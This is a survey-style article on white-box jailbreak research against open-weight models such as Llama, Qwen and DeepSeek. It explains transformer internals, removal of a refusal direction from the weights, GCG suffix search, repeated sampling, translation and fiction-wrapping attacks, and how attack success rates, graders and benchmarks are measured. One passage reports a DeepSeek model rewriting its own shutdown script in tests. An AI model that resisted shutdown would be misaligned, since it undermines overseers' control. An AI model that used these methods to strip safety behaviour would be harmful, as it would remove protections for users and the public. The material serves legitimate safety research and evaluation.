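# Open-weight models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen and DeepSeek as subjects of white-box jailbreak research

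## What open weights let a researcher see and change

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer publishes the training data and code. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are among the best-known families. Their developers fine-tune the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, a step called safety training. A jailbreak is any method that gets a safety-trained model to comply with such requests anyway.

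Many jailbreaks use only text, such as a request wrapped in an imaginary scenario or role-play, or one with disguised wording, and anyone can try them on a chatbot. Open weights also give researchers white-box access, which means they can run the model on their own machine, read the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, alter them midway, calculate which alterations would matter most, or permanently change the parameters. Researchers do this with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models partly to learn how refusal works inside a model and partly to learn how little it takes to switch refusal off. In *Depth Charge*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also argue that because attackers can download the same weights, developers should attack their own models before release and use what they find in safety training.

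### One request, followed through the model

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) uses "How to rob a bank?" as an example of a request that a safety-trained model refuses. Before the model computes anything, software puts the request into a chat template, a fixed frame of markers that open and close the user's turn and then open the assistant's turn. The software then splits the whole string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This request becomes about one token per word, plus tokens for the question mark and the template markers.

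Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer of the model adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the process in two lines, leaving out some details such as normalisation:

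$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The attention part of the layer takes in the streams of tokens 1 to $i$, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Both parts add to the stream without overwriting it, so a researcher can remove one part's contribution from that layer's sum without changing the other contributions to it.

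Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information, and each layer does it many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. One head computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head multiplies each token's stream by three matrices of learned parameters to produce a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The product $QK^{\top}$ ($K^{\top}$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped) gives a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query of one lines up with the key of the other. Dividing the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key vector, stops them from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The model discards each token's scores for later tokens. Softmax turns the remaining scores in each row into positive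 weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the weights by $V$ gives a weighted average of the values for each token. At the final token of the request, for example, a head might put most of its weight on "rob" and copy some information about that word to the final token.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer, and each produces 128 numbers per token. The layer strings these outputs together and passes them through one more matrix before adding the result to the stream. Mathematically that is the same as each head adding its own vector. "Switching off head 14 of layer 20" therefore has an exact meaning, namely setting that head's 128 numbers to zero and letting the rest of the computation run on. (Newer models complicate this slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B four heads share each set of keys and values, so an edit to the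 keys touches four heads at once, while an edit to a head's output touches only one.)

The MLP part has its own units. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko give its usual form:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma_1(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot \sigma_2(xW_{\text{up}})\big)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each expand the token's vector into a longer one. The functions $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are simple and nonlinear, and $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry. $W_{\text{down}}$ then brings the product back to the original length. Researchers call each entry of the longer vector a neuron, and pruning a neuron means setting its weights to zero.

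After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's stream by another matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again to get the next one.

A model refuses when it assigns high probability to openings like "I'm sorry" at the start of the assistant's turn. Arditi and colleagues concentrate on the template tokens that come after the user's request. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which makes these the first positions that can use the entire request. Each chosen token also becomes input for every later step, so an answer that begins with an apology continues from it.

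### Three levels of access

How much of this machinery a researcher can reach depends on where the model runs.

| Access | What the user can read | What the user can change | What the user can differentiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, text only | The finished answer | The prompt | Nothing |
| Hosted service with token probabilities or fine-tuning | The answer, plus probabilities for some candidate tokens | The prompt; with fine-tuning, also the parameters, but only through training examples that the provider accepts | Nothing directly; with probabilities, a user can compare many prompts and see which way the numbers move |
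| Downloaded weights | Every parameter, activation and probability | Prompt, template, activations and parameters | Any output, with respect to any parameter, activation or input vector |

"Differentiate" in the last column means to compute a gradient, which gives, for each of a large set of numbers, how much a chosen result would move if that number changed slightly. A researcher who has the weights can use one backward pass through the model to find how every input vector and parameter affects the probability of, say, a response opening with a refusal. With a hosted service, the researcher has to try each change to see its effect.

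Researchers cannot read or change the outputs of individual attention heads through a hosted service. The output of head 14 in layer 20, for example, is a short array that exists for a fraction of a second in the memory of the provider's machine. The interface accepts text and some settings and returns text, perhaps with probabilities, but it gives no access to that array. Hosted fine-tuning does not provide this access either, because the provider runs the training, keeps the resulting parameters and offers the tuned model through the same kind of interface. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko accordingly count a service that returns probabilities as black-box access, the same as one that returns only text.

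An open licence does not guarantee that a researcher has white-box access. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), customers can download the model or use it through the interfaces of several hosting companies. A researcher who uses one of those interfaces has only black-box access, and many tests of "open" models are done this way.

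Dashtbani and Dmitrienko define a black-box jailbreak formally. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for a harmful request, and $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the set of answers that the model should refuse to give. The attacker looks for a rewritten prompt $x'$ such that

$$f_\theta(x) \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{and} \quad f_\theta(x') \in \mathcal{Y}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

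In this definition only the prompt varies. Someone with the weights can instead leave the harmful request as it is and change $f_\theta$, either by altering activations while the model runs or by editing the parameters $\theta$. A defence that looks for suspicious wording would miss this, because the request is worded plainly.

A threat model is the set of assumptions about who attacks and what they can do. In white-box research the defender is usually the developer, who can protect the model only through training before release. The attacker then works unsupervised, with unlimited attempts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let their attacker see and edit weights and activations but rule out attackers who retrain the model on harmful examples. This is a reasonable way to isolate one weakness, but in practice nothing stops someone who downloads the model from retraining it, so a defence that holds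 under their assumptions could still fail against an attacker with a modest dataset.

Anyone who downloads a model can also delete its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. After Arditi and colleagues edited refusal out of the parameters of Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded on 22.6% of test requests with Meta's default system prompt and on 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, it succeeded on 79.2% with the default prompt and 74.8% without it, so the prompt gave no protection. The Llama 2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and the Qwen prompt is minimal, but after further analysis the researchers thought that the wording did not explain the whole difference, and that the two model families may respond differently to system-level instructions. The lower Llama figure applies only if an attacker keeps the developer's safety instructions, which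 an attacker has no good reason to do.

### Safety training and where it leaves refusal

After pretraining, a language model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, some of it toxic or dangerous. It has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers usually add that tendency in two steps.

They begin with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write suitable answers to a range of requests, including refusals for the harmful ones, and training adjusts the parameters until those answers become more probable. Preference optimisation comes next. Here each training example has a request and two answers, one better than the other. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer and then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference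 optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko give its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as one long formula, which is easier to read in two steps. The first measures how far training has moved the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, and the second compares the two answers of a pair:

$$s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

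$$\text{loss for one pair} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big)$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset. For the bank robbery request, $y_c$ (the chosen answer) would be a refusal and $y_r$ (the rejected one) a set of instructions. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability from a frozen reference copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts.

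At the start of training the two copies are identical, so the fraction equals 1 for both answers, its logarithm is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training makes the refusal four times as probable as it was and the instructions a quarter as probable, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the input to $\sigma$ becomes about 0.28 and the loss drops to about 0.56. Training continues in that direction over thousands of pairs.

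The formula rewards a shift in the probabilities of two strings of text. It contains nothing about why bank robbery is bad and does not specify where in the model the change should go, so any adjustment of the parameters that produces the shift will do. Safety training therefore leaves only a somewhat different set of numbers in the same file, with no separate refusal module that a developer could lock. Anyone who downloads the file can edit all of it, including the refusal behaviour, which is stored in the same form as the model's grammar and its knowledge of geography. Whether refusal sits in a few places or is spread across the network is an empirical question. Arditi and colleagues argue that it lies in a single direction in the activations.

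Safety training differs between model families, which complicates comparisons. Among the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma models had undergone preference optimisation, while safety training for the early Qwen and Yi models used fine-tuning alone. If a Qwen model of that generation is easier to jailbreak than a Llama model, the difference in training is one of several possible explanations.

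Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights are open, and reports strong safeguards across the risk categories it measured. Such training may well make a model harder to jailbreak with prompts, but its effects are stored in the weights, which anyone who downloads the model can inspect and change.

### Filters stay with the provider

Providers of commercial chatbots often run separate programs that check prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. These filters may be classifiers, keyword rules or other language models. They are not part of the parameter file, so a person who downloads the weights gets the model without them. DeepSeek's developer documentation reflects this separation by listing "model safety" as one of several hosted services, alongside web search and speech recognition (DeepSeek, 2026).

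A recent test suggests how much provider-side guardrails can hide. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without these guardrails and 12% with them. Rewriting a shutdown script is different from answering a harmful request, so the figures can't be applied to jailbreaks. But the model was the same in both conditions, and a researcher who saw only the filtered version would have greatly underestimated its tendency to do this. DeepSeek treats hosting and downloading as separate channels, each needing its own approval under a policy of December 2026.

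Anyone who downloads a model can add a filter. Meta has published one, Llama Guard, as an open model, and Arditi and colleagues used its second version to judge whether answers were harmful. A company that builds a product on Llama would be sensible to run something similar, but an attacker will not. The unfiltered model is therefore the right one for studying misuse, but not for predicting what a hosted chatbot will do.

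### Why these three families

Researchers use these models largely because they are convenient. Meta's Llama licence allows research and most commercial use, and only companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Qwen 3 carries the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek R1 the MIT licence, both of which allow nearly anything. The developers have also documented the architectures, so a researcher knows which matrix belongs to which attention head.

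A model's size probably matters most. A parameter usually takes two bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single good consumer graphics card. An experiment that switches off each attention head of Llama 3.1 8B in turn has to run the model over the test requests 1,024 times. A university group with one card can manage that, but it couldn't do the same with a model that fills a rack of servers.

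Researchers also tend to choose models that earlier work has tested, so that they can compare results. Arditi and colleagues tested their weight edit on Llama 2 and Qwen models because HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful test requests, already had published figures for other attacks on those models. This is good practice for each paper, but it keeps the whole field on old models.

The table lists the checkpoints (specific released versions of a model) that appear most often. Of the distilled R1 models, it includes the two in the usual size range.

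| Checkpoint | Released | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | July 2023 | 6.7 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | November 2023 | 6.9 | 30 | 32 | 960 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | February 2024 | 7.7 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | April 2024 | 8.0 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | 8.0 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
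| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | September 2024 | 7.6 | 28 | 28 | 784 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | January 2025 | 8.0 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | January 2025 | 7.6 | 28 | 28 | 784 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 8.2 | 36 | 32 | 1,152 |

The two R1 rows have the same shape as a Llama row and a Qwen row because the models are a Llama and a Qwen with further training by DeepSeek. DeepSeek R1 itself is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, far too big for most laboratories. To make smaller versions, DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Llama and Qwen models on text that R1 had helped to generate, a procedure known as distillation. The 8B version started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1, before Meta's safety training, so it did not inherit the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A paper that tests Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and the two distilled models therefore covers only two architectures,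 and its results are weak evidence about R1 itself. DeepSeek trained another model, DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat, from scratch.

### How far the newest models have moved

By December 2026, every checkpoint in that table was at least 18 months old, and all three model families had changed in more than size.

| Developer | Newest open-weight release | Date | Parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Licence |
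|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 | 42 | Meta's own, with commercial limits |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35 | about 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 | October 2026 | 552 | 8 for input, 16 for output | MIT |

Meta's newest open models no longer carry the Llama name. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes the smaller one, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics card, so it could replace Llama 3.1 8B in this research. Muse Spark Open is too demanding for most university groups to use this way. To run it at home, Meta suggests two Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

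The active parameters column reflects a design in which each token passes through only a selected part of the network. In older dense models, every neuron runs for every token, and the neurons that matter for refusal form a fixed list. When the selection changes from token to token, a neuron that matters for one request may not run for another.

Attention has changed too. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model that mixes linear and sparse attention to save memory on long inputs. Sparse attention computes scores for only some of the earlier tokens. Linear attention omits the softmax in the formula above and typically keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, so there is no grid of weights from each token to each earlier one to inspect. A researcher can still zero a unit's output and measure the effect, but methods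 that rank heads by which tokens they attend to would need rethinking. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) announced a "Causal Encoder–Decoder" architecture that uses half as many active parameters on the input as on the output. The layer where refusal takes shape in a 32-layer Llama may have no counterpart there.

Access to the weights of flagship models is also becoming less certain. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported in November that Alibaba had kept the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, single out DeepSeek for continuing to use the MIT licence while other licences become more restrictive.

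Meanwhile, most of the research still uses small dense models. Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama 3.1, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko drew their four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Findings on small dense models may well carry over to the new designs, because developers still create refusal by adjusting parameters to favour one answer over another. But few researchers have repeated the experiments on the newer models, largely because of those models' size, so this is still a guess.

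## How a successful attack is counted

Most results in this research take the form of an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack worked. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models*, define it as successful attacks divided by all attacks, which leaves open what counts as one attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use a fuller formula:

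$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, $q_i$ is the $i$-th request, and $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to it on try $t$, with at most $K$ tries per request. $J$ is the grader, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula counts requests, not answers, so if a researcher tries four requests three times each and one of the twelve answers is graded a success, the success rate is 25%, not 8%.

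An attack success rate depends on the researchers' choice of requests, number of tries and grader. Each choice can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

### The requests

Five public sets appear again and again.

| Set | Requests | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful instructions written by a language model, with many near-duplicates |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Ten requests in each of ten categories, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies |
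| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | Ten requests for each of ten malicious intentions, such as theft or sabotage |
| HarmBench | 400 | Requests labelled by subject and by type; some come with a background text, and some ask for copyrighted material |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Specific questions with checkable answers, at least 50 in each of six categories |

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built the StrongREJECT set, described in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, because they thought the older sets were poor. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that is weak on that subject fails 24 times. MaliciousInstruct includes a question that GPT-4 readily answers, about a product that is legal in many places. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that current models from the major providers refused and that a person with internet access could answer to a good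 standard within an hour.

The sets also overlap, so good results on three of them are not independent confirmations. *JailbreakBench* (2024) took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. About 10% of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench.

Some requests succeed without any attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports considerable success for unmodified JailbreakBench requests on older models and some on newer ones, possibly because providers' policies no longer forbid everything in the benchmark. When Wu and colleagues sent unmodified requests to DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat, 29% of those from JailbreakBench and 10% of those from MaliciousInstruct succeeded. An attack that scores 37% on JailbreakBench against this model therefore adds only 8 percentage points.

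### The graders

HarmBench and StrongREJECT are each the name of a grader as well as a request set, and researchers often use one without the other.

The oldest automatic method searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it also counts gibberish as a success.

Wu and colleagues count an answer as a success if Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 labels it unsafe. The HarmBench classifier is a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned only for this task. It receives the request and the answer and returns yes or no according to written rules. For example, vague or very short answers do not count, and an answer to a request for a program must contain actual code.

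StrongREJECT replaces yes or no with a graded score. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has its ratings rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does any other answer with the lowest rating on both scales. Souly and colleagues report the average score, while Nguyen and colleagues count every score above 0.5 as a success, so the two figures are not interchangeable even though both lie between 0 and 1.

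Researchers usually check other grading methods against human judgments. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared the median ratings with the scores from several automatic graders. Scores in this table run from 0 to 1, except the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Grader | Average overrating | Average size of error | Rank correlation with humans across attacks |
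|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT instructions, GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT fine-tuned small model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The negative correlation for keywords means they did worse than a random ranking would. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used for that column, the attacks that keywords ranked highest tended to be ones that people ranked low. Souly and colleagues were testing their own grader, which calls for some caution, but the HarmBench classifier came from another group and did almost as well.

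### How far graders disagree

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B (an older chat model built on Llama) and Qwen 3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases when judged by refusal keywords, 62.7% when judged by a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% when judged by a Qwen 3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions. It was the best of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the worst by the third. The measures disagreed because, for 31 of the 50 requests to Vicuna, the answer they inspected only translated the request back into English, so it contained neither a refusal nor any help.

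Methods other than keyword matching also differ in strictness. An attack that hides the request in layers of fiction got 0% from the fine-tuned classifier and 37.3% from the Qwen 3 grader. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen 3 grader against human labels, so its figure may be wrong. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found an average error of 0.384 when a Qwen model applied StrongREJECT's method to human-labelled answers, whereas Souly and colleagues had reported 0.077 with GPT-4o mini. The accuracy of the same grading instructions can evidently vary with the model that follows them.

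Studies that compare graders with people also disagree, and at first sight the differences are large. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found that the HarmBench classifier matched human labels on 82% of answers from undefended models, and the weakest of its four graders on 69%. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 answers and agreed with each other on 93.4%, while three general chat models agreed with one or other expert on 88.5% to 97.1%. But *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that three general chat models caught only 6% to 65% of the real successes among 596 labelled answers from HarmBench. The HarmBench classifier caught 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm.

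*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four graders, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, performed only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests.

I think the selection of answers explains much of this gap.

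For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people reviewed only answers that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any grader gets right. By the paper's counts, they judged 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) to be harmful. Many of the answers came from an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If 10 of 10,000 answers are truly harmful and a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it produces about 50 false alarms and at most 10 real successes. A grader can therefore be accurate on an ordinary mixture of answers but unreliable for finding the few successes among thousands of attempts.

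Human judges also disagree about whether a model has refused. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two annotators who judged whether answers were refusals reached a kappa of 0.757, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic grader in that study labelled many answers that people had judged to be refusals as compliance. *PandaGuard* (2025) found only moderate agreement among its language-model graders, and keyword matching consistently gave higher success rates than any of them.

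### Whether the answers are useful

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

The researchers suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, and designed two experiments to separate a model's ability to answer from its willingness. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model that its developers had retrained to comply with nearly anything. Because Dolphin rarely refuses, a lower score had to reflect a worse answer. The jailbreaks that worked best at stopping other models from refusing tended to lower Dolphin's scores. In the second, they wrapped 171 harmless multiple-choice questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o, with a similar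 result. Two attacks that use a second language model to rephrase the request were exceptions and produced good answers.

These experiments covered only prompt-based attacks. An edit to activations or weights gives the model no strange wording to decode, but it may damage the model in other ways. Researchers have to measure that damage separately, and a relevance score is not enough. Wu and colleagues measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the request. On MaliciousInstruct, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84 both with and without their attack, although the unmodified model complied with only 1% of the requests. Apparently, a refusal that mentions the subject can score as high as an answer.

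An attack can also be counted as successful when the answer is wrong or useless. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged compliance, so a program that would not run could still count as harmful. The paper cites Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks contained invented or practically useless instructions. StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring usefulness, but a convincing answer may still be false.

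### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the requests and grader must measure that quantity properly in both cases.

Their main example of a failure on the first condition involves Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses gradients to search for text to append to a request. A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B and 89% for their own method, which samples answers under many generation settings. But GCG got one final answer per request, while the new method got the best of 392. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries is

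$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Repeating a request is a strong attack by itself, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unmodified requests, with the randomness of the output turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, under a somewhat different grader. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of their 50 requests 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness. The success rate was 100% by keywords, 50% by the Qwen 3 grader and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. With one try, it had been 0% by both automatic measures.

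The second condition fails when a grader makes different mistakes on different models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate with one try per request, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{E(ASR)} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. Suppose attacks on two models both have a true success rate of 50%. On the first model, the grader catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks 14 points safer, even though the grader is 80% accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report grader accuracy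 separately for each model and each attack.

They leave out attacks that need access to the weights, saying that these attacks require a different set-up. Both problems still arise with such attacks. A researcher can sample an edited model once or fifty times, and an edit that makes answers rambling or repetitive may change how often the grader errs.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect grader, a test on 100 requests is a small sample of all the requests that someone might make. Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85% of JailbreakBench for Llama 3.1 8B. A standard way to put a 95% interval around such a figure is the Wilson formula:

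$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.85$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the centre is 0.837 and the margin is 0.070, so the interval is about 77% to 91%. If another method scores 80 out of 100 on a separate sample, the 95% margin on the difference is about 10 points either way, so the 5-point lead could easily be luck. Testing both methods on the same requests can narrow that margin, but only if the researchers analyse the results request by request.

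Adding requests to a test set reduces the margin of error slowly. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within about 5 points with 90% confidence in the worst case. AdvBench's 520 requests should give a narrower margin, but near-duplicates reduce the set's effective size. None of these margins includes grader error.

### One attack, four scores

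Two papers from early 2026 ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and got very different results.

| | Chu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Request sets | AdvBench; StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench; MaliciousInstruct |
| Grader | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 8B |
| Success without an attack | 1.0%; 1.6% | 6%; 1% |
| Success with GCG | 48.1%; 18.3% | 10%; 3% |

The choice of requests clearly affects the success rate. Chu and colleagues used the same model, attack and grader on both sets, yet the rate fell by 30 points from AdvBench to StrongREJECT. GCG scores highest here on AdvBench, which was introduced in the same paper as the attack.

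The choice of grader may matter as much. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Qwen 3 8B, GCG's success rate was 74% when graded by keywords, 24% by the fine-tuned classifier and 28% by the Qwen 3 grader. For Llama 3.1, the two papers graded different answers with different graders, so readers can't tell from their figures how much of the gap comes from the answers and how much from the graders. The length of the search, the chat template and the system prompt can also change the outcome. Chu and colleagues used GCG's official configuration and averaged three runs.

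Sample size may be another difference. Wu and colleagues describe both of their sets as having 100 requests, but all 24 success rates for prompt attacks in their main comparison are multiples of one thirtieth after rounding, unlike the rates for the untouched models and for their own attack. This suggests, but does not prove, that they ran the prompt attacks on only 30 requests from each set. If so, 10% means three successes, with an interval from about 3% to 26%, and 3% means one success, with an interval from about 1% to 17%. The 10% would then be compatible with Chu and colleagues' 18% on StrongREJECT, but not with their 48% on AdvBench.

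The 48% and 3% figures each give the success rate of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B at one level of effort, on one list of requests, as judged by one grader, so neither is a general measure of the model's robustness. A low figure means that this search usually failed, but an attacker with the weights can use other methods. Chu and colleagues tested the refusal-removal method of Arditi and colleagues on the same model with the same grader, and it succeeded on 94% of AdvBench and 87% of StrongREJECT.

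## Refusal as a direction in the activations

The refusal-removal method that succeeded on 94% of AdvBench depends on a difference between chat models' activations for harmful and harmless requests. Much of this difference lies along one direction, a fixed combination of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. Researchers can measure the difference without changing the model, but to find out whether refusal depends on it, they have to change the activations and see whether the model's refusals change.

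### What a probe can read

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation $x$ by a learned weight and sums the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$. A high score indicates a harmful request. Researchers mostly judge probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

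Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes to 12 small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests for each. The average AUROC was 0.982 on a test that included HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests not used in fitting. This average makes the probes look slightly better than they are. At a threshold where only 1% of harmless requests caused a false alarm, they detected about 80% of the harmful ones. A simpler kind of probe, with an AUROC of 0.975, detected about 71%.

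A high score can also come from punctuation alone. The harmful requests in AdvBench all end in a full stop, and most instructions in Alpaca, the usual harmless comparison set, do not, so a classifier that uses only punctuation separates the two almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting anything.

Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Four of the 12 models were copies from which other people had already removed refusal using the method of Arditi and colleagues. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well in these copies and in the originals, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003, so the information was still there after the edit that stops models from acting on it. Probes also worked on four base models, which had no chat training.

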